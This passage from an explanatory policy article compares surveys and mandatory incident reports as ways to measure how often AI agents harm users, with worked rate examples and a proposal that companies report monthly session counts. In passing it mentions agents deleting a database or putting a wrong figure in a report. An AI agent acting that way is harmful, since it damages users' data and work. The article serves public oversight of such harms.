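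Surveys can cover every company's products, as well as harm that people discover after a session has ended. They are also efficient, because each respondent can report on many sessions. If 2,000 people each run 100 sessions a year, and every session carries the same 0.1% risk of harm, about 190 of them will be harmed at least once. But respondents can report only what they noticed and remember, so surveys would still tend to miss a wrong figure in a report and pick up a deleted database. They also can't reach people who died. Most of the surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite measure use instead of harm. One from October 2025 found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health support at least once a week.

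Mandatory reports may be the most complete record of the harms they cover, but they cover few harms. In the earlier example of a law limited to very large losses, companies would report 64 of the 1,000 harms. Dividing by a million sessions gives 0.0064%, which is the correct rate for very large losses but about 16 times too low for harm in general. Even that calculation requires knowing the number of sessions. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform in use, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

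US rules on self-driving cars have the same gap, since companies must report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report miles driven by month and place, split by whether a human was supervising. A similar rule for AI agents could require companies to report the number of sessions each month, split by whether the agent could change live data.
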